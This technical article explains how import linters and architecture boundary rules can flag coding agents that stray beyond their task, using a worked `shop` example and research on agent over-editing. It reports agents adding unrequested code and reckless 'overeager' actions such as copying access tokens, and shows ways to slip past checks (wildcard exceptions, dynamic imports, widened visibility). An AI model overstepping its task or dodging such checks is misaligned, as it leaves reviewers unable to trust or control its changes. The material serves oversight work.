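# Using architecture boundary rules and import linters to check whether a coding agent stayed within its task

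## What boundary rules say, and what they leave unsaid about a task

A coding agent is a program, built around a language model, that takes on a whole programming task. A developer describes what should change. The agent reads the project, makes a plan, edits files and usually returns its work as a pull request, a set of proposed edits that people can review before they become part of the project. Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Copilot work this way. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) cites an estimate that 22% to 29% of active projects on the code-hosting site GitHub showed traces of agent use by early 2026.

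Any sizable project consists of components, which are named parts that its developers treat as units. A component is usually a folder or a package (a folder of code that other code can load by name). When one component uses another, that use is called a dependency, and in most languages it appears as an import statement. For example, if a file in the component `orders` contains the line `import shop.catalog`, then `orders` depends on `catalog`. A change to `catalog` may break `orders`, but not the reverse. Because the direction of a dependency matters, many teams arrange their components in layers, where each layer may depend on those below it but not on those above.

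A boundary rule is a machine-checkable statement of which components may or may not depend on which. Ghimire and Damian give an example from an open-source project, where code in `pgqueuer/core/` must not import from `pgqueuer/adapters/`. Tools such as ArchUnit (Java), import-linter (Python) and dependency-cruiser (JavaScript) collect a project's dependencies and report the forbidden ones. Each tool has its own notation for the rules.

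### Why a sign of overreach would be useful

Agents often do more than the task needs, and running the project's tests, as reviewers usually do, doesn't reveal it. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) gave several models a function with a one-line bug. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, including input validation and a resampling step that nobody had requested. Its version passed the same five tests as the one-line fix. A reviewer would still have to read all 60 lines and decide whether they were safe.

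Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) give the best numbers for whole projects in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*. They took 7,660 successful patches by 18 models, undid each block of changed lines separately, and reran the task's tests. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python tasks, an average of 11% of a patch's blocks were unneeded, meaning that the tests still passed without them. On DeepSWE, which has longer tasks in five languages, about 20% were. Goel and colleagues treat these figures as upper bounds because tests miss some behavior that a developer wants. Human developers' patches scored about the same or slightly worse, so the problem isn't limited to agents, although on SWE-bench Verified human patches did better under a stricter check that also compares behavior. Reviewers have more reason to worry that 89% of the unneeded blocks on SWE-bench Verified changed what the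 program does.

Extra edits can also break a fix that would otherwise have worked. *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a request to add a header option to the code that writes one table format in the astronomy library astropy. A plain agent run did this in 24 lines and passed the hidden tests. A second setup added a debate between a reviewer model and a critic model, and the reviewer's comments included a question about what would happen if a user called the reading function separately. The agent then added a `read()` method and removed a stable class variable, and the resulting 32-line patch failed.

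*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) uses the word "overeagerness" for surprising, sometimes reckless actions that go beyond what the user would expect. Unlike sabotage, these actions still serve the user's goal. The paper cites reports by Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot about this behavior in their own models. Some of these cases, such as copying access tokens to another machine, don't change the project's source code, so no boundary rule could catch them.

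A developer reviewing twenty pull requests from coding agents wants to know which ones to read most closely. Someone who trains agents has the same problem on a larger scale and needs the answer in one of two forms.

The first is a label, which Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines as the "answer" part of a training example, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. Here the example would be a task and an agent's change, and the label would be "stayed within the task" or "went beyond it". *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) defines a label of this kind, EXTRA_EDITS, for a change that handles the target functions correctly but also modifies functions or files that the task didn't require. The definition exempts whatever the fix mechanically needs, such as a helper function that the fixed code calls.

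The other form is a reward, a number that training tries to push up. NIST's *reinforcement learning* entry describes a model that learns to optimize its behavior according to a reward function by getting feedback from an environment. Zhu and colleagues used a simple one. A repair that fails the tests gets −0.2. A repair that passes gets

r = 0.1 − e,

where e is the size of the edit beyond the smallest known fix, as a share of the code's length. A tidy repair with e = 0.04 earns 0.06. A sprawling one with e = 0.35 earns −0.25, which is worse than not fixing the bug at all. To compute e one has to know the smallest fix, and Zhu and colleagues knew it because they had planted the bugs themselves. Ordinary tasks come with no such reference. Boundary rules don't need one, and that is most of their appeal here: a program can check them on any change, in a project where nobody knows the ideal patch.

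### Intended and implemented architecture

A boundary check compares a project's intended architecture, the structure its developers mean it to have, with its implemented architecture, the structure its code has. *Warnings* (Li, Liang and Avgeriou, 2022) defines the gap between the two as architecture erosion. It attributes erosion to direct violations of the intended architecture and distinguishes it from architecture drift, in which extensive changes introduce design decisions that the intended architecture neither includes nor forbids. So architecture researchers already accept that a project can come to differ greatly from its intended architecture without breaking any of its rules.

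The standard method for comparing the two dates from 1995, when Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan, in *Software Reflexion Models* (1995), proposed the reflexion model. An engineer supplies three things:

- a high-level model, which is a sketch of boxes and the arrows expected between them;
- a source model, which is a list of dependencies that a tool extracts from the code, such as function calls;
- a map that assigns files or functions to boxes.

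The tool uses the map to convert every dependency in the source model, such as a call between two functions, into an arrow between two boxes. Let H be the set of arrows that the engineer drew and M the set that the tool derived. An arrow in both sets is a convergence, a dependency that the engineer expected and the code has. An arrow only in M is a divergence, a dependency that the code has but the engineer did not expect. An arrow only in H is an absence, a dependency that the engineer expected but the code lacks.

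In the paper's main example, a developer who knew Unix memory management wanted to understand NetBSD, a version of Unix with about 250,000 lines of code in some 1,900 files. The source model held over 15,000 calls, but the map needed only seven lines because one line could cover every file with "pager" in its name. The memory policy code called the pager, as the developer expected, so this was a convergence. The file system also called the pager, which was a divergence because the developer had not drawn that arrow. On inspection, these calls came from optimizations in the file system that relied on information from the pager. The developer had also drawn an arrow from the pager to the file system, which was an absence because the code contained no such call.

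Murphy and colleagues also tried the method on a layered program, and a few modules that ignored the layering showed up as divergences. A boundary rule now does much the same thing, but they meant to compare two models and explicitly not to enforce a structure. Later tools did add enforcement. In *Introduction of Static Quality Analysis in Small and Medium-Sized Software Enterprises*, Gleirscher, Golubitskiy and colleagues (2016) describe an intended architecture of components and allowed relationships, expressed as rules, with the source code mapped to the components. In *Live Architecture Models for Cloud-Native Architecture-as-Code*, Mamatin and Salov (2026) call reflexion models the foundational example of this kind of checking. They distinguish detection, which reports a mismatch once it exists, from prevention, which blocks the change that would cause it. A team can use a boundary rule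 for either. Boundary rules mostly no longer report absences, where an expected dependency is missing from the code, because a layer rule permits the top layer to use the bottom one without requiring it to.

The reflexion model takes three inputs, and the task is not one of them. This did no harm in the 1990s, because the engineer using the model knew the task and decided where to look. A Microsoft engineer who used the method to extract a component from Excel worked for more than four weeks and built a map of over 1,600 entries. Much of the inconsistency left at the end had never been investigated, and Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan report in *Extending and Managing Software Reflexion Models* (1997) that almost all of it was in parts of Excel irrelevant to the job. An automatic check on an agent has no engineer to decide which inconsistencies are relevant to the task.

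### One task, four changes

Take a small Python package called `shop`, with five components in four layers:

```
web
orders
billing     catalog
common
```

Each component may import from lower layers but not from higher ones. `billing` and `catalog` are independent siblings in the same layer, so neither may import the other.

The task is to fix a rounding error in order totals. A function in `orders` rounds each line before adding them, so three lines of 1.004 add up to 3.00 instead of 3.01. Four agents each return a change that corrects the total.

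- **Change A** edits only `orders`. It moves the rounding to after the sum.
- **Change B** makes the same fix and also rewrites how `catalog` caches product data. It adds no import.
- **Change C** makes the same fix and also has `billing` import the new rounding function from `orders`, although nobody had reported a wrong invoice.
- **Change D** edits only `orders`, but gets its rounding by importing a price-formatting helper from `web`.

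The imports in C and D both point upwards in the stack, so both break the layer rule.

| | Every edit belongs to the task | Some edit lies outside the task |
|---|---|---|
| **Breaks no boundary rule** | A | B |
| **Breaks a boundary rule** | D | C |

A boundary check separates the rows of this table, passing A and B and failing C and D. The columns separate the agents that strayed from their task, B and C, from those that didn't. A developer who uses the check to detect overreach would therefore miss the new caching code in B and get a false alarm on D.

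The mismatch arises because a boundary rule limits what the code may look like, whereas task scope, the set of changes requested or needed for a task, limits what a change may do. A tool can check a boundary rule using only the code as it stands after the change, so it would report the same violation today if a developer had added C's import three years ago. Judging task scope requires the code before and after the change, as well as the task. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines overeager actions by comparing what an agent did with what it was asked to do. An action is overeager if the prompt neither explicitly nor implicitly authorized it and it changes the state of the system or reads something sensitive.

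The difference is visible if we keep a code change the same and alter the request or the rules. If the request had been "invoices and orders show different totals", C's edit to `billing` would belong to the task and C would move to the left column, but its import would still be forbidden. If the team instead dropped the layer rule, C and D would move up a row, and the caching rewrite in B would still be something nobody asked for.

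Whether D is out of scope is debatable. A project's standing rules arguably apply to every task in it, and on that view an agent that breaks one has exceeded its authority wherever the edit sits. This is a fair reading if scope means permission, as it does for Qu and colleagues. It is still useful to keep D separate from C, because the reviewer of D wants the same work done another way, perhaps with the helper moved down into `common`, while the reviewer of C wants part of the work removed. Using a single mark for both would hide the difference between two requests to the agent, or between two lessons in training.

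Edits that go beyond the task without breaking a boundary rule (B) probably matter most in practice. Goel and colleagues examined 14,591 code blocks that agents wrote on SWE-bench Verified and found that 2,607, or 18%, were outside every function the developer's own patch had touched. Ghimire and Damian checked 7,480 real commits (saved sets of edits) against the dependency rules that projects had written down for agents and found only 14 new violations. The ratio of these figures is not meaningful, because they come from different populations and a function is far smaller than a component. Still, most overreach probably doesn't involve a forbidden import.

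The rules also come with a list of components and an assignment of files to them, which helps with B. A program can use these to list the components each change edits: `orders` alone for A and D, `orders` and `catalog` for B, and `orders` and `billing` for C. If someone has estimated beforehand that the task involves only `orders`, then B and C each contain a component crossing, which is an edit to a component outside the ones the task involves. The program can find these crossings without examining any imports.

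A crossing is still only a hint about scope, because checking for crossings can miss unrequested edits and flag necessary ones. In the astropy case, the unrequested edits were in the code for the same table format as the request, so a map of components would have shown nothing unusual. If the faulty rounding in `shop` had come from a helper in `common`, the right fix would have been to edit `common`, but that edit would have counted as a crossing if the estimated scope was `orders` alone.

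## Writing and reading the rules in the main tools

Boundary checkers differ in language and notation, but most of them go through the same steps. Change D from the `shop` example is a convenient case to follow. Suppose its agent put this on line 3 of `shop/orders/totals.py`:

```python
from shop.web.formatting import format_price
```

1. The checker parses every source file, which means that it breaks the text into grammatical units, and picks out the ones that refer to other code. In Python these are mostly import statements. Some checkers read compiled files instead.
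2. It builds the dependency graph. Every module (in Python, a single importable file) becomes a point, and every reference becomes an arrow. D adds an arrow from `shop.orders.totals` to `shop.web.formatting`.
3. It maps modules to components, usually by folder or package name. The new arrow now runs from `orders` to `web`.
4. It tests the arrows, or whole chains of them, against the rules.
5. It reports each rule break, meaning each dependency that a rule forbids, usually with the file and line.

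These steps don't run the project, so programmers call the method static analysis. It works on code that fails its tests, and it needs no test data.

Step 4 is a lookup. Let c(m) be the component of module m, and let F be the set of ordered pairs of components that the rules forbid. An arrow from u to v is a rule break if (c(u), c(v)) is in F. For a layered project, F follows from the stack. Give each component of `shop` a rank, counting from the bottom: 1 for `common`, 2 for `billing` and `catalog`, 3 for `orders` and 4 for `web`. Then (x, y) is in F whenever x and y are different components and

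rank(x) ≤ rank(y).

Five components make 20 ordered pairs, and this condition forbids 11 of them. Change C adds an arrow for the pair (`billing`, `orders`), whose ranks are 2 and 3. Change D adds one for (`orders`, `web`), whose ranks are 3 and 4.

Some rules also forbid indirect imports, where one module reaches another through a chain of modules in between. In a layered project, this check adds something only if some modules have no layer. If every module has one, and every import either goes to a lower layer or stays within its component, no chain can end in a higher layer than it started in, so any forbidden chain must contain a forbidden direct import.

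### import-linter

import-linter checks Python projects. It calls a boundary rule a contract and reads its contracts from a configuration file. A single contract covers all 11 forbidden pairs in `shop`:

```ini
[importlinter]
root_package = shop

[importlinter:contract:shop-layers]
name = Shop layers
type = layers
containers =
    shop
layers =
    web
    orders
    billing | catalog
    common
exhaustive = true
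```

The layers run from highest to lowest. The vertical bar, or pipe, marks `billing` and `catalog` as independent. A colon in its place would let them import each other freely, and a single line can't mix the two. Anyone who reads the file to learn what an agent was allowed to do should look at that character first, because nothing else in the contract distinguishes the two policies. With change D in place, the command `lint-imports` would print something like this:

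```
shop.orders is not allowed to import shop.web:

-   shop.orders.totals -> shop.web.formatting (l.3)
```

A layers contract also checks indirect imports. Import Linter's *Layers* gives the example of a module called `utils` that the contract doesn't list. If `utils` imports the high layer, the low layer may not import `utils`. Suppose `exhaustive` is off and `orders` already imports an unlisted module, `shop.utils`. If an agent then adds an import of `web` to `shop.utils`, the contract breaks, and the report's heading names `orders` and `web`, neither of which the agent edited. The new import appears in the chain printed below the heading, so a program that reads only the heading would attribute the violation to the wrong component.

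The `exhaustive` option makes the contract fail if the container holds a module that isn't on the list of layers. An agent that fixed the rounding error by creating a new package, `shop.rounding`, would break the contract even if all the package's imports pointed downwards. This comes closer to detecting out-of-scope work than most boundary rules do, since a reviewer of a small bug fix would want to know about an unplanned component. The team (or the agent) can easily silence the failure by adding the module's name to a second list, `exhaustive_ignores`. The contract also fails when a listed layer no longer exists, so renaming `billing` to `invoicing` would break it without any forbidden import. Putting a layer's name in parentheses makes that layer optional.

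A contract can name several containers, each with its own copy of the layers. If the shop had separate packages for Europe and America, `shop.eu` and `shop.us`, one contract could apply the same layers to both. It would stop `shop.eu.common` from importing `shop.eu.web` but not `shop.us.web`, because Import Linter treats each container as a separate architecture. Preventing the import of `shop.us.web` takes a second contract.

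Import Linter's *Contract types* lists four more kinds of contract besides layers. A forbidden contract prevents one set of modules from importing another, and it is the natural choice when a team cares about one boundary and has no opinion on the rest:

```ini
[importlinter:contract:orders-not-web]
name = Orders must not use web
type = forbidden
source_modules =
    shop.orders
forbidden_modules =
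    shop.web
```

This would catch change D and miss change C. Like a layers contract, it follows chains unless the team turns that off.

A protected contract names the modules to guard and lists the only modules that may import them. Protecting `orders` and listing only `web` as an allowed importer would catch C, where `billing` imports the new rounding function. The contract covers only direct imports, so `billing` could still reach `orders` through an allowed module.

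An independence contract prevents a set of modules from depending on each other. Indirect imports count too, so an import that looks unrelated can break the contract. Suppose `orders` imports `catalog`, which the layers contract permits, and an independence contract covers `billing` and `catalog`. Change C then creates the chain `billing` → `orders` → `catalog`, which breaks both contracts. Because one new line of code can cause two failures, the number of broken contracts is a poor measure of how far an agent strayed.

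The last kind, acyclic siblings, forbids cycles between modules in the same package, such as `web` importing `orders` while `orders` imports `web`. It requires the fewest decisions from a team, which doesn't have to choose an order of layers. But whether a change breaks the rule depends on what the rest of the code already imports. Change C completes a cycle if `orders` already imports `billing`, and otherwise passes.

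All of these contracts accept a list of exceptions, `ignore_imports`, with one import per line in the form `shop.orders.totals -> shop.web.formatting`. Adding that line would make change D pass. By default, import-linter reports an error if an exception matches no import in the code, so an exception can't go unnoticed after someone removes the import it allowed. Exceptions can contain wildcards, where `*` stands for a single module name and `**` also covers everything nested below it. The exception `shop.orders.** -> shop.web.**` would turn off the boundary between the two components altogether, and the contract would still pass.

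### ArchUnit

ArchUnit is a library for Java, and its rules are Java code that runs alongside the project's unit tests. If the five components of `shop` were Java packages, the layers would look like this:

```java
layeredArchitecture()
    .consideringAllDependencies()
    .layer("Web").definedBy("com.shop.web..")
    .layer("Orders").definedBy("com.shop.orders..")
    .layer("Billing").definedBy("com.shop.billing..")
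    .layer("Catalog").definedBy("com.shop.catalog..")
    .layer("Common").definedBy("com.shop.common..")

    .whereLayer("Web").mayNotBeAccessedByAnyLayer()
    .whereLayer("Orders").mayOnlyBeAccessedByLayers("Web")
    .whereLayer("Billing").mayOnlyBeAccessedByLayers("Web", "Orders")
    .whereLayer("Catalog").mayOnlyBeAccessedByLayers("Web", "Orders")
```

The order of the lines doesn't matter here. Each `whereLayer` line lists the layers that may use a given layer, and the four lines together define the stack. `Common` needs no line because any layer may use it. These rules forbid the same 11 pairs, but a reader has to work out the stack, which import-linter's list shows directly. They are also easier to get wrong. For example, leaving "Orders" out of the line for `Billing` would forbid a dependency that the team meant to permit.

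ArchUnit reads bytecode, the compiled form of Java, so it can't check an agent's half-finished change until the project compiles. Bytecode contains no import statements, so if the agent imported a class from `web` and never used it, ArchUnit would report nothing, whereas import-linter would report the equivalent line in Python. ArchUnit does catch code that uses a class by its full name without importing it. It can miss a dependency on a constant, because compilers copy some constants into the code that uses them. If `orders` only reads a fixed number defined in `web`, the compiled `orders` may contain the number but no trace of where it came from.

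Besides whole architectures, a team can write single rules, which mostly take the form "classes that … should …":

```java
noClasses().that().resideInAPackage("com.shop.orders..")
    .should().dependOnClassesThat().resideInAPackage("com.shop.web..")
```

The two dots stand for any number of packages. The examples in ArchUnit's guide often put dots on both sides, as in `..service..`, which matches any package with `service` somewhere in its name. In `shop`, the pattern `..orders..` would also match `com.shop.web.orders`, which might hold the web pages about orders, and the rule would then treat part of `web` as part of `orders`. These patterns map files to components, so a mistake in them produces false alarms that look like real violations.

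The verb in the rule also determines which dependencies it catches. `accessClassesThat` covers calling another class's methods or constructors and reading or writing its fields. `dependOnClassesThat` is broader and also covers, for example, a method in `orders` that merely takes an object from `web` as a parameter. A team that wants to catch every form of change D needs `dependOnClassesThat`. The failure message repeats the text of the rule, then gives the calling method, the method it calls, and a position such as `OrderTotals.java:14`.

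The call to `consideringAllDependencies()` makes the rules cover code outside the five layers. A new package `com.shop.rounding` that used `web` would break the rules, because the first `whereLayer` line permits no outside users. Another setting counts only dependencies between the named layers, so it would allow the same package. According to ArchUnit's *Class Architectures.LayeredArchitecture.DependencySettings*, considering fewer dependencies makes rules easier to write and reduces false positives, but lets some unexpected violations through. Agents readily create new files and packages, so the stricter setting is probably better for checking their work.

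A slice rule sorts classes into groups by package name and then makes a demand on the groups. For `shop`, the line

```java
slices().matching("com.shop.(*)..").should().beFreeOfCycles()
```

puts each component in its own slice, because the bracketed star captures the first name after `com.shop`, and forbids cycles among them. Replacing the ending with `notDependOnEachOther()` would forbid all dependencies between slices. That is too strict for the whole of `shop`, where `web` must use `orders`, but it fits `billing` and `catalog` if the team supplies its own assignment of classes to slices and ignores the rest. ArchUnit stops after it has found 100 cycles, and prints at most 20 dependencies for each arrow in a cycle, unless the team changes these settings. In a badly tangled project, then, the length of the report isn't a count of the problems, and one more cycle might not change it.

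Two further ArchUnit features bring back parts of the reflexion model from 1995. ArchUnit can read a component diagram in PlantUML, a text format for drawing diagrams, and use it as a rule. Each box in the diagram carries a package pattern, so one file holds both the engineer's sketch and the map from the sketch to the code. A dependency with no arrow in the diagram breaks the rule, and Murphy and colleagues called this a divergence. ArchUnit does not report an arrow that has no matching dependency. Alternatively, developers can keep the rule next to the code it governs by annotating each package with its `allowedDependencies` and the `exposedPackages` through which others may use it.

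ArchUnit can also check things that have little to do with components, such as whether certain classes follow a naming convention or whether any class prints to the console instead of using the project's log. Developers who use the test results to detect overreach should leave these rules out, because an agent can name a class badly while staying within its task.

### dependency-cruiser

dependency-cruiser checks JavaScript and TypeScript. It has no notion of a layer. A rule is a pair of conditions, `from` and `to`, on the paths of files, and each condition is a regular expression, a pattern that text can match. A sample rule in the tool's introduction, dependency-cruiser's *Dependency cruiser*, forbids code outside the `test` folder to import from it. With the components of `shop` as folders under `src`, three rules do the work of the layers contract:

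```json
{
  "forbidden": [
    {
      "name": "common-not-up",
      "severity": "error",
      "from": { "path": "^src/common/" },
      "to": { "path": "^src/(web|orders|billing|catalog)/" }
    },
    {
      "name": "middle-not-up-or-across",
      "severity": "error",
      "from": { "path": "^src/(billing|catalog)/" },
      "to": {
        "path": "^src/(web|orders|billing|catalog)/",
        "pathNot": "^src/$1/"
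      }
    },
    {
      "name": "orders-not-up",
      "severity": "error",
      "from": { "path": "^src/orders/" },
      "to": { "path": "^src/web/" }
    }
  ]
}
```

`^` marks the start of the path and `|` means "or". In the second rule, `$1` stands for whatever the brackets in `from` matched, so `billing` may import from `billing` and `catalog` from `catalog`. The first rule covers four of the forbidden pairs, the second covers six and the third covers one. Change C breaks the second rule and change D breaks the third. The closing slashes are necessary because `^src/web` without one would also match a folder called `src/webhooks`.

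The command `npx depcruise src` runs the check. It fails if the code breaks any rule with severity `error`. Violations of `warn` rules appear in the output but don't stop the build, so a program that checks only whether the command succeeded will miss them.

A configuration may also have a section called `allowed`, which lists permitted dependencies. The tool reports any dependency that matches none of the entries. For `shop`, the list would have to cover the nine permitted pairs, imports between files within each component, and the project's third-party packages. This takes more work than listing prohibitions, but it catches dependencies that nobody thought to prohibit. For example, if an agent added a new library to round numbers, the tool would report it under the `allowed` list but not under the three rules above. These reports are warnings by default, according to the tool's configuration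 schema, so a team that wants them to fail the build has to raise their severity.

The third section, `required`, states which dependencies certain files must have. dependency-cruiser's *rules reference* includes a rule that controllers, the parts of a web application that handle incoming requests, must each import the framework's base controller. This is an exception, since modern tools tend to ignore missing dependencies. Another example, from the schema, is that each source file should have a test file with a matching name that imports it. Under such a rule, an agent that adds one file to `orders` must also add a test, possibly in another folder, and a reviewer should treat that test as part of the task.

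By default, `from` and `to` describe a direct import. Adding `"reachable": true` to the `to` part of a forbidden rule extends it to chains of any length, so a rule can forbid every import path from `common` to `web`. According to the release notes for version 4.22.0, the attribute was originally meant to find code that no starting point of the program can reach, and rules with `"reachable": false` still do this. Such a rule could reveal that an agent wrote a helper module and left it unused, an extra edit that layer rules would not detect. Since version 16.8.0-beta-1, required rules can also use reachability, so a file can satisfy one through an intermediate module.

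Chain rules make rule breaks harder to locate. godep cruiser, a separate tool that applies the same kinds of rule to Go, reports the line of the first import in the path. If the agent added the third import in a path of four, the reported line is one it never edited. In such cases, comparing the reported line with the changed lines doesn't show whether the agent caused the break.

The command `depcruise --init` writes a first configuration with some general rules, for instance against circular dependencies, packages missing from the project's own list of dependencies, and orphans, which are files with no connection to any other. A project that has run only this command has a working checker but no rules describing its intended architecture, so a clean report means much less than one from the rules above.

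### Rules about who may use a component

The rules so far sit in a central file and describe the project from above. With a visibility rule, the owners of a component state who may use it, much as a protected contract does, but usually in a file inside the component. Bazel, a build system, works this way. Each folder has a build file, and the one for `orders` could contain:

```python
py_library(
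    name = "orders",
    srcs = glob(["*.py"]),
    visibility = ["//shop/web:__pkg__"],
)
```

Only the build file of `web` may now list `orders` among its dependencies. To make change C, an agent would have to add `orders` to the dependencies of `billing`, and the Bazel build would then fail. Go has a similar rule in the language. Code in a folder named `internal` is available only to code under that folder's parent, so `billing` cannot use a rounding function in `shop/orders/internal/`.

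Breaking a rule of this sort stops the program from building, so these rules protect boundaries well but give reviewers little evidence that an agent tried to cross one. The agent notices the failure, tries something else, and submits a change that contains no violation. If it instead widened the visibility to get past the rule, the edit appears in a build file. Any edit to a `visibility` line during a bug fix deserves a reviewer's attention, whatever else the change contains.

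Nx, a build tool used mostly for JavaScript and TypeScript, lets developers give each project tags such as `scope:orders` or `type:ui`. They then use a lint rule (a check on the source text) to set which tags may depend on which, so one rule can cover many components. Tags can also group projects across layers, and a tag like `scope:orders` is closer to how people describe tasks than a layer's rank is.

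Packwerk is Shopify's tool for Ruby on Rails, a framework for web applications. Rails code typically has few import statements, because the framework loads a file when the program first uses a constant (a name such as `OrderTotal`) that the file defines. Packwerk therefore treats references to constants as dependencies between packages. It originally also checked that code outside a package used only the package's public constants, but that check is now in a separate set of extensions. According to Packwerk's documentation, the developers chose to avoid false positives even if some real violations go unreported. That choice is better for a reward or a training label than the opposite would be, because a false positive would train the agent to avoid something harmless.

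### What static checkers miss

Because of this choice, Packwerk doesn't check method calls or objects passed around the program. If `web` passes one of its objects to `orders`, and `orders` calls a method on it, then `orders` depends on how `web` works without naming `web`. The same can happen in Python, where a function can accept any object without importing its type. Packwerk also misses code loaded outside the framework's standard loader, for example with an explicit `require`.

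Dynamic loading creates the same gap in other languages. The agent in change D could have written

```python
import importlib
formatting = importlib.import_module("shop.web.formatting")
```

and import-linter would have found no import of `web`, because the component's name occurs only inside a piece of text. Java programs can do the equivalent through reflection, a feature for finding and calling classes by name at run time. Many frameworks rely on it to connect components according to a configuration file. These dependencies are real, but ArchUnit would have to interpret the text or the configuration to find them.

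Components can also depend on each other through something outside the code. Suppose `catalog` writes prices to a database table and `billing` reads them from it. Neither imports the other, so every rule in this section passes. If the caching rewrite in change B altered when that table gets its new prices, invoices could be wrong, but the dependency graph would not change. Network calls can hide a dependency in the same way. `orders` could get its formatted price by sending a request to an address that `web` serves. This is a worse design than importing the helper, but the rules would still pass.

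Type-only imports pose the opposite problem, because it is debatable whether they should count. TypeScript developers write `import type` when they need another module's type to check their code but nothing from it at run time, and the compiler removes the line. Dependency-cruiser ignores these imports unless the team sets an option to examine the code before compilation. In Python, developers put similar imports under a condition that is true only during type checking, and import-linter counts them unless it is configured to ignore them. The same harmless import can therefore break a rule in one project and go unreported in another because of the tool and its settings, not the agent's behavior.

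The best measurement of what checkers miss, even among ordinary dependencies, is about a decade old. *Accuracy Test of Software Architecture Compliance Checking Tools* (Pruijt, Köppe and colleagues, 2015) sets out a Java benchmark with 34 types of dependency. Twenty-five are direct, such as calling a constructor, reading an inherited variable or converting an object to another type, and nine are indirect. In each of 64 test cases, a class breaks a rule through one type of dependency. Another 64 cases copy those classes into packages that no rule restricts, so any violation reported there is a false positive.

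*The accuracy of dependency analysis in static architecture compliance checking* (2017) tested ten tools, which reported an average of 77% of the dependencies in the test code. In a second test, on the mind-mapping program FreeMind, they reported 72% of the dependencies within one module. The tools' results differed widely, and all ten had room to improve. Ten types of dependency were hard to detect, and a count in five open-source systems suggested that these types are relevant to real programs.

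The benchmark isolates each type of dependency on purpose, so its results don't mean that a checker misses a quarter of rule breaks like those in C and D. Many of its test classes inherit their variables from a shared base class, which means the class under test contains the use of a variable but not its import or declaration. An agent that adds a dependency in the usual way leaves several traces, and a checker needs only one of them to detect the dependency between two components. The test also predates ArchUnit, import-linter and dependency-cruiser, so its averages don't describe them. It does show that a clean report is weaker evidence than a reported rule break, particularly when the code reaches another component by inheritance or through an intermediate class.

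### The four changes under each kind of rule

In the comparison below, `web` already imports `orders`, `orders` imports both `billing` and `catalog`, and the checker finds every import. Changes A and B get the same result in every row because neither alters a dependency between components.

| Rule | A: fix in `orders` only | B: also rewrites cache in `catalog` | C: `billing` imports `orders` | D: `orders` imports `web` |
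|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | passes | passes | breaks | breaks |
| Allowed list with the nine permitted pairs | passes | passes | breaks | breaks |
| Forbidden: `orders` may not import `web` | passes | passes | passes | breaks |
| Protected: only `web` may import `orders` | passes | passes | breaks | passes |
| Independence of `billing` and `catalog` | passes | passes | breaks, through `orders` | passes |
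| No cycles between components | passes | passes | breaks | breaks |
| Exhaustive list of components | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Required: every page in `web` imports the login check in `common` | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Visibility: `orders` open only to `web`, `web` open to nobody | passes | passes | breaks | breaks |

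## Testing whether the rules describe the code

The comparison above assumes that `shop` obeyed its rules before any agent touched it, but many real projects don't obey theirs. When a checker reports that `billing` imports `orders`, the import may be a mistake, the rule may never have described the project, or the map may put a file in the wrong component. In the last two cases, a reviewer learns nothing about the agent from the report. A team can find out which of these causes is common in its project by auditing the rules once before using them to judge changes.

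### The audit

1. How much of the code can break a rule? Count the files in which a new import could make some rule fail. Separately, count the files that belong to any named component.
2. How many breaks exist today? Run the checker with all exceptions switched off, along with any baseline (a stored list of old rule breaks that the check ignores). Group the results by pair of components.
3. Does each rule state a fact or a goal? Compare the date of the rule with the dates of the imports that break it. Version control records both.
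4. Does anyone fix the breaks? List the breaks from a year ago and see which are gone. Note whether somebody changed the code, the rule, the map or the list of exceptions.

Coverage is easy to overestimate, because a layers rule never restricts what the top layer imports. None of the 11 forbidden pairs in `shop` starts in `web`. Suppose the project has 200 files: 90 in `web`, 40 in `orders`, 25 each in `billing` and `catalog`, 10 in `common`, and 10 in a folder of scripts outside the five components. The map covers 190 files, or 95%, but only 100 files, or 50%, could break the layers rule by importing another component. An agent asked to fix one page could rewrite every other page in `web` without breaking the rule. Counting recent changes instead of files gives a more realistic figure, since developers edit some components far more than others.

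When hundreds of existing violations involve the same two components, the cause is more likely to be a wrong rule or a wrong map than hundreds of separate mistakes. A sample of the violations is worth reading, because the checker can also be wrong. Shopify warns in Packwerk's documentation that the tool reports false positives if a project customizes how its code loader handles names and folders.

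### Rules that developers wrote for agents

Ghimire and Damian carried out much of this audit on a large scale. They took their rules from context files, such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, which give a coding agent instructions about a project. They started with a public dataset of real GitHub projects and kept 3,346 whose context files named at least one folder or file.

A keyword filter picked out 1,645 sentences that might contain a rule, such as those with "never" or "only" near "import". A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, then selected the dependency rules among them and translated each into a structured form that lists the folders it covers, any exempt folders, and the folders or outside packages it forbids. The model had the project's list of folders, so it could match a phrase like "the GUI" to a folder. Of the 1,645 sentences, 357 stated a rule, and a program could check 176 of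 those. Splitting sentences that held several rules and removing duplicates gave Ghimire and Damian 184 rules in 115 projects. Ghimire reviewed every rule against its sentence and the code.

An ordinary program, not the model, then checked the imports much as import-linter does, skipping tests, examples and type-only imports. It ran on the code as it stood when someone wrote the rule, and again on the code from early 2026.

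The program flagged 51 of the 184 rules as already broken on the day of writing. Ghimire confirmed 33 of these, or 18% of all the rules. A second reviewer agreed with 49 of the 51 verdicts, but had seen Ghimire's answers first. Most of the 18 rejected cases were translation errors, where the structured form didn't match the original sentence or left out an exception. A team that translates its own written rules into checks should expect similar errors and read the offending imports before concluding that a rule is broken.

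The program also missed breaks in five of 40 sampled rules that had seemed to hold. At that rate, about 16 of the 129 rules that seemed to hold throughout would also be broken, and roughly a quarter of the 184 rules would not describe the code. This is a rough estimate from a small sample, but it suggests that 18% is too low.

In 26 of the 33 confirmed cases, every offending import was older than the project's first context file, so the code already broke the rule when it was written. People wrote most of these rules, since 24 of the 33 arrived in commits with no trace of an agent. Rules about outside libraries were wrong from the start more often than rules about the project's own components (24% against 15%), and several of the library rules described a move away from a library.

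The number of offending imports over time helps to separate these cases:

| Rule, shortened | Offending imports when written | Offending imports in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Don't import the interface library MUI, which the team is removing | 132 | 74 |
| No `encoding/json` in business code | 107 | 107 |
| `hopsworks_common` must not import `hsfs` or `hsml` | 127 | 124 |
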